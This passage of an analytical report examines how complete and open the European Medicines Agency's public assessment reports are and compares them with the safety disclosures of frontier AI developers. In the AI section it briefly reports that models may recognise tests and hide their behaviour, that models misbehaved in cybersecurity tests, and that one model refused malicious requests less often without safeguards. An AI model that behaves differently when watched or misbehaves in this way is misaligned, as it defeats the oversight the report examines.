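| Whether there was evidence of longer survival | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence of better quality of life | 8 | 0 | 0 |

(For the second row, the article's abstract gives 25 lay summaries and one passage of its results gives 24.) The assessors' doubts rarely appeared in any of the three texts, except for some about whether the results would apply to patients outside the trials.

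The survival figures also show which way the omissions went, which comparisons of EPARs with fuller records seldom do. Seven uses had evidence of longer survival, and EMA mentioned it in the lay summaries for four of them. The other 25 had no such evidence, and by the researchers' count EMA didn't make this clear in any of their summaries. A patient who reads several of these summaries will therefore learn about survival only when there was evidence that a medicine extended it. This may be because the writers summarised what the trials found and had nothing to report where a trial hadn't shown an effect on survival.

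Patients can easily assume that a drug prolongs life when they aren't told that this is unknown. In *The good, the bad, and the uncertain*, Davis (2023) told EMA's working parties of patients and health professionals about a randomised experiment with nearly 900 American adults. Participants read that a drug shrank tumours or delayed the growth of the disease, and some were also told that it was unknown whether the drug made people live longer. Those who weren't told this were more likely to conclude that it did. EMA's lay summaries use similar phrases. For example, the one for Fotivda said that patients "lived for longer without their disease worsening".

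Atezolizumab (Tecentriq), for cancer of the bladder and urinary tract, is an example of a drug whose assessment report expresses more doubt than its lay summary or leaflet. In the assessment report, EMA's experts disagreed about approval because of "substantial uncertainties" about whether the drug worked. A trial of 931 patients had failed in its main goal, which was to show that patients lived longer on the drug than on chemotherapy. EMA wrote in the lay summary that patients lived "slightly longer" on the drug, 8.6 months against 8, "although the difference could be due to chance". The leaflet said only that Tecentriq "helps your immune system to fight your cancer".

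Davis and colleagues classed that lay summary as potentially misleading. This seems a little harsh, because EMA did warn that the difference might be due to chance. But few readers would guess from the summary that the trial had failed.

Other cases are clearer:

- For rucaparib (Rubraca), an ovarian cancer drug, the lay summary reported that tumours responded in 65% of patients. That was a subgroup chosen after the trial. In the main group the figure was 54%, which EMA left out.
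- Ropeginterferon (Besremi), for a slow-growing blood cancer, missed the main goal of its trial. It succeeded only on a secondary measure, and only after the permitted margin had grown from 10 to 20 percentage points. Neither the lay summary nor the text for doctors mentioned this, although the assessment report did.

The leaflets are the hardest to improve. Companies write them, and EU law allows but doesn't require information on benefits, so EMA can't make companies include it. Nearly all the leaflets explained how the drug acts in the body, which a patient may take as proof that it works. EMA has more freedom with the lay summary, because it writes the text and could change the template without a new law. EMA's 2006 template told writers to state whether a medicine cures a disease or only relieves it, but Davis and colleagues found that the texts for patients and doctors rarely did so.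 By their reading, 28 of the 32 uses were not meant to cure.

These results depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as complete or misleading, and the researchers didn't test the texts on patients. The results also cover only cancer drugs, for which evidence at approval is often limited. In a reply from ESMO, the European society of cancer specialists, Professor Blay pointed out how difficult it is to be reliable, clear and exhaustive in a document that everyone can understand. This is a good reason to leave out most technical doubts, but a weaker reason to leave out whether a drug has been shown to prolong life, because that takes only one sentence.

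The evidence is less clear on how much patients want to read about how a drug works. In a consensus exercise reported by Davis, 92% of participants considered it essential to know what difference a drug made in studies, 79% what is unknown about its benefits, and only 12% how it works. In an EMA survey, however, patients named how the medicine works among the most helpful parts of the overview, along with its benefits and side effects. Both findings can be true, since people may find an explanation helpful without considering it essential.

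### Patients' own ratings in other diseases

*From clinical trials to informing clinical decision-making* (Sauchelli, Levy and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison for medicines outside cancer. It covers patient-reported outcomes, which are patients' own ratings of things like pain, tiredness or quality of life, for 140 uses of new medicines that EMA recommended between 2018 and 2022.

The assessment reports contained such ratings for 98 of the 140 uses. For 63 of those 98, the text for doctors or the leaflet included at least one statement about them. The rate was much lower in an earlier review of cancer medicines that Sauchelli and colleagues cite. Trials in that review had collected patients' ratings for 100 of 128 uses, but the text for doctors mentioned them for only 22.

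The statements that were included were nearly all favourable. Of the 64 uses with statements (counting one leaflet that had no ratings), the statements described a benefit for 60 and no effect for two. This looks like selection in the drug's favour, but the study can't establish that because it doesn't give the omitted results.

The design of the trials explains some of the pattern. The shorter texts always included patients' ratings when these were the main measure of a trial (24 of 24). Companies must normally succeed on the main measure to win approval, so most of those results were bound to be good. Ratings from trials without a control group were included for one use in nine. EMA has good reason to be cautious with these, because patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better for that reason alone. Of the uses with data on quality of life, 38% had a statement about it,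 compared with 79% for symptoms.

AbbVie, a drug company, paid for the study and employed two of its authors. The authors regret that there aren't more of these statements, which they describe partly as a way for companies to communicate a product's value. The missing negative results would be at least as useful to patients.

### Who reads the reports

The leaflet comes in the medicine's box, but patients have to look for the overview on EMA's website. Ester's *Medicine overviews* presents an EMA survey answered by 276 patients or members of the public and 135 health professionals. In the first group, 44% knew that EMA publishes plain-language summaries, and 36% knew that they exist in all EU languages. Among the professionals, the figures were 67% and 48%.

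The main reason patients (76%) and professionals (62%) gave for not using the overviews was that they did not know about them. One respondent had never heard of them despite belonging to an EMA group. People who did use them were generally satisfied.

Awareness among the general public is probably far lower than 44%. The patients in this survey used EMA's website for information about medicines almost as much as they used national ones, which can hardly be typical. The satisfaction figures have a similar problem, because people who already use a text and choose to answer a survey are likely to approve of it. Their approval also doesn't show that they understood it. In Leeds, participants failed 13 of 19 points when tested on the original summary, yet most then said they had no problem with its language.

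The most detailed views on the full assessment report come from interviews that Barbier, Mbuaki and colleagues held in early 2019 for *Regulatory Information and Guidance on Biosimilars and Their Use Across Europe* (2022). They spoke to 14 health professionals and people from drug companies who knew about biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines.

These experts valued EPARs as a record of how EMA had reached its decision, and those from industry used them to learn about competitors' products. They found newer reports more detailed and better organised than older ones, as auditors had also found. But they said readers needed to "read between the lines". They wanted EMA to explain why it had considered something acceptable, not just state that it was.

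Most of the 14 doubted that practising doctors would read an EPAR, because the reports are too long and complex and many doctors don't know they exist. One, who worked in industry, said, "If you're a prescribing physician, you won't read the EPAR I think." Several asked for a shorter version that would explain why EMA had accepted the copy as similar enough, which the overview doesn't do. EMA had already added a concluding section on this to its newer reports on biosimilars, and one health professional said it made the main points easy to find.

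The interviewees were guessing about other people's habits. The 14 specialists were also too few to represent Europe's doctors, and the researchers had found them through professional organisations and their own contacts. Their guess does fit the little that is known about visitors to EMA's website. The European Medicines Agency (2017) surveyed these visitors and found that 60% of those who answered worked in the drug industry. The other 40% included patients, doctors and academics. But the survey covered the whole website, and company staff have many reasons to go there besides reading EPARs.

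Doctors may still benefit from assessment reports they don't read themselves. In introducing a survey of health professionals for EMA and a hospital pharmacists' association, Brassart and Peppard (2016) assumed that people use the reports mainly to write treatment guidelines and independent information on medicines. Several of the biosimilar experts said that medical societies read EMA's material and pass on the main points to their members. If doctors do get the information indirectly, an unclear passage in an EPAR could mislead many of them through a single guideline, and they would have no reason to suspect it.

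## Records of timing, redaction and access to the underlying data

Readers can check an unclear passage in an EPAR against the company's study report or the patients' data only if EMA or the company releases those documents in a readable form. Records of delays, redactions and refusals mostly measure this access. They can't show whether an assessment report is accurate or well argued, since EMA could publish a poor report promptly. A re-analysis of patient data, however, tests the figures themselves.

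### How long readers wait for the first report

EMA aims to publish the first assessment report within two weeks of the Commission's decision, but this target doesn't show how long EMA actually takes. Even when EMA meets it, readers may wait months after the committee's opinion, because the Commission has to decide first. The Commission authorised Leqembi five months after the committee's positive opinion, so a report published at the two-week limit would have come out five and a half months after that opinion. If EMA had published at the time of the opinion, outsiders could have read the dissent while the Commission was still considering the case.

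In the meantime, readers have the short summary of the opinion and the committee's minutes, which EMA usually publishes the month after the meeting.

EMA's general guide gives a target of publishing clinical study reports two months after the Commission's decision. *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), EMA's questions and answers for companies, gives a target of 120 days after the committee's opinion. The two dates are about a week apart if the Commission takes its usual 67 days to decide. In a case as slow as Leqembi, they would be three months apart, and the 120-day target would fall before the Commission's decision.

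Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, publishes similar reports, called AusPARs. In *Transparency in drug regulation* (2016), EMA and the Australian regulator present both kinds of report as part of their commitment to openness and as a way for the public to learn why each regulator approved or refused a medicine. This fairly describes the reports' purpose, but the two regulators were writing about their own work, and their account doesn't establish that readers can always get a report when they need it. Keyter and colleagues, for instance, had to do without the Australian report on one of their three drugs.

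### Later changes and safety reviews

After approval, companies apply for new uses and doses, and regulators add warnings as more patients take the medicine. EMA assesses these changes too, but doesn't publish a full assessment report for every change.

| Event after approval | When EMA plans to publish its assessment report |
|---|---|
| New use approved | About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision |
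| New use refused | 4 to 5 weeks after the committee's opinion |
| Application for a new use withdrawn | Within 3 months of the company's letter |
| Other change to the authorisation | In general, only if EMA considers the change particularly important |
| Formal EU review of a safety concern | About 1 week after the Commission's decision |
| Joint review of companies' periodic safety reports | Only if the resulting changes are of significant clinical relevance |

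EMA decides which changes are important enough for it to publish an assessment report. For the others, it updates only the product information and a list of the procedures since approval. A doctor can see that a medicine has a new warning, but may not be able to see how strong the evidence for it was. If EMA rejects a minor change, or the company withdraws it, EMA usually doesn't update the EPAR.

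Prescrire's *European Medicines Agency* (2022) gives two examples of reports that EMA did not publish. Prescrire, the French drug bulletin, has long been in dispute with EMA over access to documents, so its article is a complainant's account. In 2017, after a death linked to selexipag (Uptravi), a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, EMA's safety committee published a few lines. It did not publish its 79-page report, which contained details of the deaths, the company's answers and the committee's analysis. In the second case, EMA extended the use of the antidepressant duloxetine to children with an anxiety disorder by changing the section on doses, but did not publish the 38-page report behind that decision.

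Prescrire later obtained the selexipag report on request, with only slight redactions, so confidentiality can't explain why EMA hadn't already published most of it.

Regulators also require some companies to run further safety studies after approval. Researchers recently used EMA's public documents to try to trace 84 such studies completed between 2012 and 2020. They found the resulting regulatory decisions for only 39. For two-thirds of those, the record included an entry such as "update of RMP" (the risk management plan), with no detail of what had changed.

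The researchers found outcomes for more of the later studies, 56% of those that finished in 2018–2020 compared with 25% of those that finished in 2012–2014. Some of the missing outcomes may have been public but impossible to match to a study. EMA's documents gave the study's number in the EU register for only five of the 84 studies, so the researchers had to search by title, acronym or protocol number. Using a single number for each study could largely solve this problem.

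For a larger study in *The BMJ*, researchers checked EMA's public catalogue in February 2024 for the protocols (the plans written before a study starts) and results of studies done after approval. EU law requires companies to post both for studies that regulators impose as a condition or specific obligation of the authorisation. EMA only recommends posting them for other studies. The table uses the figures in BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* and adds together the two legally required categories.

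| Type of study | Protocol available | Results available (finished studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Posting required by law | 97 of 145 (67%) | 78 of 87 (90%) |
| Other studies in an EU risk management plan | 419 of 625 (67%) | 304 of 401 (76%) |
| Only in a non-EU risk management plan | 87 of 129 (67%) | 56 of 81 (69%) |
| Not in any risk management plan | 715 of 1,292 (55%) | 547 of 853 (64%) |

The legal duty seems to get more results published, although regulators may also follow these studies more closely. It makes no visible difference to how many protocols are published. For a third of the studies where the law requires a protocol, readers couldn't check whether the researchers had changed their main question or method after seeing the data.

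The catalogue figures are a snapshot and depend on how promptly someone updated each entry. They also measure the conduct of the companies and others who run the studies more than that of EMA's assessors. But a conditional authorisation is granted on the promise of further evidence, and a reader of the original EPAR needs that evidence to judge whether the approval was sound.

### Asking EMA for documents

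Anyone can ask EMA for the documents underlying an EPAR, and EMA publishes some clinical reports without being asked.

The first route was of little use for getting trial data until a dispute that began in 2007. Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark asked for the clinical study reports on two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. EMA refused, to protect the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and in November 2010 he found EMA's argument unfounded. EMA then adopted a policy of releasing study reports, companies' safety reports and its own assessments on request.

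The number of pages EMA releases varies a lot from year to year. It fell from 318,013 in 2019 to 110,995 in 2020, according to Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip* (2021). Risk management plans, which EMA did not yet publish routinely, were the most requested type of document in 2020. EMA received 732 requests in 2025, mostly from the drug industry, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

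Prescrire's best-known example of redaction, from before the 2010 ruling, is the Swedish report on rimonabant that Perehudoff also showed. The EU had authorised the drug in 2006, and it left the market a few years later because it could cause depression and suicidal thoughts. While doctors were still prescribing it, Prescrire asked EMA for the report, in which the Swedish agency, as rapporteur, had assessed the company's safety data. EMA sent it with the equivalent of 61 of its 68 pages blacked out. (Perehudoff's lower count of readable pages can also be right if some pages were partly readable.)

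The blacked-out document was the Swedish rapporteur's report, not an EPAR, and EMA offered to send its own report based on it instead. The case still matters for how far readers can trust an EPAR, because much of the published text comes from the rapporteur's report. Without an unredacted copy, Prescrire couldn't see what EMA had left out when it condensed the Swedish report.

Prescrire acknowledges that access improved greatly from 2011. EMA then released almost everything Prescrire asked for, about 40 items a year. The main exceptions concerned medicines under review. In 2011 EMA refused to send data on bladder cancer in patients taking the diabetes drug pioglitazone because a review was in progress. That review took nine months. EMA gave the same reason for withholding a safety report on fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, after a patient had died within 24 hours of the first dose.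 By Prescrire's calculation, the fingolimod review had begun 34 minutes before EMA's deadline for answering the request.

Delays grew from 2015, when EMA began introducing a queue in which it handles one request per requester at a time. In 2019 Prescrire asked for a scan of the packaging of Ravicti, a medicine for a metabolic disorder. The 11-page scan took 91 working days to arrive. EMA counted 16 of those days, leaving out 65 in the queue and 10 in which the company could go to court. Another request, for five documents totalling about 200 pages, took eight months and blocked all of Prescrire's other requests during that time. In 2014, EMA had sent nearly 5,000 pages in three months.

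By early 2022, Prescrire expected to receive only one document of about 200 pages and six packaging scans a year. It had withdrawn several requests because the answers would have come too late to be useful.

EMA's executive director replied in May 2022, and Prescrire printed her letter with its own comments. The table sets the main complaints beside the answers in *EMA's response to Prescrire's analysis of EMA's transparency policy* (Cooke, 2022).

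| Subject | Prescrire's complaint | EMA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The queue | Small requests take months, which discourages people from asking | It lets EMA serve as many people as possible, and the Ombudsman found it fair in 2019 |
| Ten days' notice to companies | Too generous, and almost automatic | It applies only if EMA and the company disagree, so that the company can go to court |
| Refusals during a review | Doctors can't get safety data when they need them | They are temporary, and EU law allows them to protect EMA's decision-making |
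| Requesters without ties to industry | EMA should take their needs into account | EMA treats everyone equally and does not judge their intentions |
| Resources | EMA needs more staff for this work | The Commission and Parliament decide on resources, and requests have increased dramatically |

Cooke was right about the ten-day notice. Prescrire accepted that its article had left out the condition, but said a 2021 letter from EMA had made the notice look routine.

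Cooke's answer on the queue is weaker. The Ombudsman's ruling concerned a journalist who had received 63 responses in 15 months, far more than Prescrire could expect by 2022. Cooke also didn't dispute the 91 days. Since EMA starts counting only when a request reaches the front of the queue, its figures can show a quick response to someone who has waited for months. Applying the rule of one request at a time to everyone doesn't solve this problem, because it is a serious inconvenience for a bulletin that needs many short files and only a minor one for a company that wants a single file.

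Her letter doesn't mention rimonabant, so the exchange doesn't show whether EMA would still defend those deletions. Under the later policy, however, EMA did release similar reports, such as the one on selexipag.

Companies have gone to the EU courts to stop EMA from releasing study reports. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of release in the leading case. But Prescrire found that EMA sometimes refused to release unrelated documents while such cases were under way.

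One bulletin's requests aren't enough to tell how long the average requester waits, but its account is consistent with the experience of Erhel and colleagues, who still lacked data on most of their 89 trials a year after asking EMA for the study reports.

### Clinical reports that EMA publishes without a request

EMA adopted its policy on publishing clinical reports in 2014 and put the first ones online in October 2016. Anyone could read them without giving a reason or joining a queue. By Prescrire's count, EMA published documents from 141 procedures in 2017 and 2018. It suspended the programme in late 2018, citing the work of moving from London to Amsterdam, and later made an exception only for covid-19 medicines.

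The programme has largely resumed. EMA restarted it in September 2023 with medicines containing new active substances and planned to widen the scope in 2025 (Quigley, 2024, *Clinical data publication*). Since the committee's opinions of May 2025, the programme has covered nearly all new applications, including those that companies withdraw or the EU refuses, and applications for major new uses. In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, about as many as in 2024. Before the suspension, it averaged about 70 procedures a year.

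Several gaps remain:

- **The years of the suspension.** EMA did not publish reports as it went along for most medicines it assessed between late 2018 and 2023. In the programme for a webinar, EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070)* (2024), it promised to discuss "legacy procedures", which probably means these.
- **Biosimilars and generics.** EMA has excluded them, so anyone who wants to fill the gaps in EPARs on biosimilars still has to request the company's documents.
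- **Data on individual patients.** The 2014 policy planned to publish these in a second step, for which EMA set no date. EMA also calls the 2025 expansion "step 2", but that covers more applications, not more detailed data.

It is harder to measure how much EMA and the companies black out. Cooke wrote that in the programme's first year, about one page in 10,000 had redactions for commercial reasons. Prescrire gives examples of much heavier redaction. More than half of a clinical study report of almost 26,000 pages on the diabetes drug Jardiance was blacked out. For the covid-19 vaccine Comirnaty, a third of a 257-page overview of the trials and almost half of a 2,000-page study report were blacked out.

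These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Cooke's figure leaves out redactions for other reasons. Long study reports often contain listings of individual patients, which companies have to remove or anonymise. That may explain much of the Jardiance case, though Prescrire doesn't give a reason. A count of black pages can't show how much useful evidence is missing, because one page of side-effect results may matter more to a doctor than thousands of pages of patient listings.

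The vaccine redactions are more troubling, because most of the affected chapters were about side effects or why people left the trial. The stated reason was that the trial was still running and interim results could reveal who had received the vaccine. EMA told Prescrire that publication might bias the rest of the trial. This concern is legitimate, but it would apply to many conditional authorisations, so outsiders would be least able to check side effects when the evidence is most uncertain.

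### Re-analysing the trials behind EPARs

Even an unredacted study report contains the company's own analysis, and researchers need the data on each patient to check it. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) tried to get these data for a sample of the trials EMA had relied on.

Researchers went through 173 EPARs on medicines approved from 2017 to 2019 and found 292 main studies. They picked 62 at random and requested the data from the 40 companies and other sponsors responsible for them. If a sponsor didn't answer, they sent up to three reminders.

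The researchers received data for 10 of the 62 studies, or 16%. Half of these datasets took more than 253 days to arrive. Of the other 52 studies, 13 had data that were unavailable because the study or an extension of it was still running, and nine had data that were unavailable because of confidentiality. Some companies judged that the project lacked scientific merit, although a journal had reviewed and accepted its plan before the work began. Forty of the 52 studies without data belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

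The statistician re-analysed the ten trials from their protocols and data, without seeing the study reports, the articles or the companies' programs. The team judged that the re-analysis supported the original conclusions for all 23 main results. This was clear at once for five trials, but for the other five the team first had to check how its method differed from the company's.

For nine of the ten trials, the EPAR, the study report and the journal article also gave identical results. The exception was a trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression. EMA and the US regulator had asked for different statistical methods, so the EPAR's figures differed slightly. The researchers found spin, which is presenting a treatment as better than the results justify, only in this trial's journal article. The higher dose had not convincingly beaten placebo, so under the trial's plan the company should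 not have tested the lower dose. The article presented the lower dose's result anyway and described the trial as supportive evidence that the drug worked.

Siebert and colleagues' recalculations are the best evidence so far that the main figures in EPARs are correct. But they covered only the main results, and most of the slips in the Leqembi report were in other figures. A few of the recalculated estimates also differed noticeably from the originals. For one comparison in a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the two effect sizes were 1.05 and 0.82 standard deviations. Both are large, so the conclusion didn't change, and the company explained that anonymising the data had made an exact match impossible.

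The ten trials may also not be typical of the 62, because a company that doubts its own analysis has more reason to refuse access to the data. But many of the refusals concerned unfinished studies, where the company may simply have had a policy of waiting. Siebert and colleagues counted all of the other 52 as not reproducible, so their headline figure is that outsiders could reproduce only 16% of the studies. That figure measures access to data and doesn't mean that the other 84% were wrong or that the EPARs misreported them.

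The low rate matters more in Europe than it would in the United States. The US regulator re-analyses trial data itself, but according to Siebert and colleagues, EMA does not. So when the EPAR and the company's study report give the same number, the assessors may simply have copied it. For most of the 52 trials without data, quite possibly nobody outside the company had ever recalculated the main result.

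## Who writes the public safety documents on frontier AI models today

Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when they come out, write nearly everything the public can read about those models' safety. For medicines, EMA's assessors write the public report, though they may copy sentences from the company's dossier and leave its statistics unchecked. A medicine can't get an EU-wide authorisation without their assessment.

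The main document is the system card, in which the developer reports its own tests of a model at release. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue at greater length that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Document | Writer | Who checks it | Does official permission depend on it? | What the public may not see | When it appears |
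|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Outside testers, on some topics | No | Whatever the developer leaves out, within the law | Usually at release |
| Risk report | Developer | Sometimes an outside reviewer | No | Passages the developer redacts | From time to time |
| Model report under the EU code | Developer | The EU's AI Office | No | Everything except a summary, and sometimes that too | Goes to the AI Office around release |
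| Transparency report under California law | Developer | The state's attorney general can sue over it | No | Trade secrets and security details | By release |
| Test results from a government institute | Institute | No fixed outside check | No | Whatever the institute doesn't publish | Irregularly |
| Audit under the White House accord | Auditor the developer hires | A committee of the developer's board | No | Possibly everything | No date |
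| US government review before release | Federal officials | Nobody outside government | In practice, it has at times | Everything so far | Not published |

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The executive summary reads in places like the benefit-risk part of an EPAR, giving a finding on each kind of danger and then a judgement.

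Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could help create a new kind. It placed Opus 5.5 above the first but below the second, because the model still had weaknesses that kept it from replacing scarce experts. Anthropic also concluded that the model was far from able to replace the company's own researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) was low.

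The card includes unfavorable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in the public version, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking people and influence operations.

Anthropic also sometimes makes its overall judgement less favourable. Three weeks earlier, the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had become less certain after developers disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

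The Leqembi report includes Eisai's case, the committee's answer and the names of the sixteen members who disagreed. Anthropic's system card contains only the company's case. Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It has no duty to publish staff disagreements about any of this.

### A risk report built from claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and lists the argument's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment and a section on what the company redacts.

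This format makes the reasoning easier to attack, which is a real advantage. The third claim, for example, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it:

- experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely
- experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely
- the actual training process is somewhat unlikely to have produced it
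- the company's alignment tests suggest that it is unlikely

Four moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. If a model can hide its behaviour whenever it recognises a test, the first and last reasons could both be wrong. At the medicines regulator, a rapporteur would ask the company about this and publish at least part of the discussion. Here a reader can raise the objection, but Anthropic doesn't have to reply.

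The risk report covers models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, including one identified only as "Model 2", whereas an EPAR is published after a medicine is authorised. Some of the worst AI scenarios involve a model that the developer is already using on its own systems, so a report published only after public release could come too late.

### How complete the documents are

Researchers have begun to score developers' disclosures against checklists, much as Picavet and colleagues scored EPARs on orphan medicines. Two studies from December 2025 show how much the scores depend on the checklist.

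The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rated 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from a model's training data and computing power to how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had added new indicators and rated several developers for the first time.

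*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models against a 23-item list, with almost half the weight on safety tests and critical risks. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in deception, false statements and child safety. The same team found 947 different section names in the documents of five frontier models and 100 smaller ones, including 97 names for sections on how to use the model.

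xAI came joint last on one list and near the top of the other within the same month. The two lists measured different things, and neither result is much evidence of how dangerous xAI's models are. IBM got a high openness score, 95, but it doesn't build the most capable models.

Both studies could count missing items but could not tell whether the missing results were bad, as was also true of the EPAR audits that used only the public report. Nobody has published an AI equivalent of IQWiG's comparison with study reports. Such a comparison would need a fuller record that outsiders can read, which German law provides only for drugs.

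In 2025, a group of researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It might come to play the role that CONSORT plays in medical journals, but developers don't have to follow it.

### Outside testers and reviewers

Developers give some outsiders access to models before release. The best known is METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks by themselves. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, and the same text is in Anthropic's system card.

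METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based these views on ordinary programming access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and had reached them by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. It refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, dated 5 November, for which it saw far more internal information.

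METR says openly that Anthropic didn't pay for the work, and that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. A company whose medicine is under assessment can't edit EMA's text. METR's approval should prevent a distorted summary, but readers can't see which sentences Anthropic changed, and the arrangement exists only because Anthropic agreed to it.

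Reviews of a developer's argument are rarer than tests of its model. In October 2025 METR published its comments on an Anthropic pilot report about the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. This is probably the closest thing in AI to a rapporteur's assessment, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and could publish its report and release its model regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

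Others comment without special access. Two days after the new system card appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one heading, he complains that Anthropic is gaslighting its readers about a category of risk. Writers in this position are roughly where the drug bulletins were with the early EPARs. They have no obligations to the company and can find contradictions and weak arguments in the published text, but they can't find out what the company left out.

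### What European and Californian law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can put a general-purpose model on the market without prior approval, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Most large developers have signed a code of practice, finished in July 2025, that sets out how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

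Under that chapter, the developer writes a model report and sends it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what would make that justification invalid. It also has to include any reports from independent evaluators and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. The developer should submit the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim version.

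A model report contains much of what an EPAR does, but the company writes it and the public doesn't get to see it. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they can skip the summary if the model is no riskier than an earlier one they have already assessed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by fining developers, restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal. It doesn't have to publish its own view of a model report.

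California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, by contrast gives officials less to read before release and the public more. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A longer document such as a system card can serve as the report. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 mentions tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet this law.

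Developers may cut trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the removal allows, and keep the full version for five years. EU medicines law places no similar requirement on EMA, so on this one point a reader of a Californian transparency report is better protected than a reader of an EPAR.

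No state official assesses the report before the model comes out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, whose copies of those reports are exempt from public records requests. An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

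### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release since 2024, with the developers' consent. Late that year they published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Civil servants wrote the reports, which named the models and gave methods and results for tests in areas such as hacking and biology. The institutes didn't say whether the models were safe enough to release, and the developers didn't need their agreement to release them.

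They have no duty to publish either. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models without revealing which model got which result. The report is useful for following the field, but anyone who wants to know about a particular model has to rely on the developer's card. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The American institute did publish critical evaluations in 2025 of DeepSeek and Kimi, two families of Chinese models that anyone could already download.

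The American body has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The center belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If so, a published test could reflect what the White House wants to say about a company, and readers would have trouble telling whether it did.

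### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

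*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

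The auditors' reports go to the board, and neither the four layers nor the dated commitments include publishing their findings. A company could choose to release a report, and some probably will if the findings are good. A duty to publish prevents this selective release.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai is right about this gap, although she runs a company that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

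An AI developer can apparently choose its reviewer, narrow the questions and take its next model to a friendlier reviewer. A drug company has no such control over its rapporteur, the questions or the committee that assesses its next application. This control is a bigger problem than who pays for the review, since drug companies' fees also supply most of EMA's budget.

### Who decides on a release, and who gives reasons

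No government body in the United States, the EU or the UK now publishes an assessment explaining a decision to allow a frontier model's release. The EU and the UK do not make such decisions, and US officials have made some without making their reasons public.

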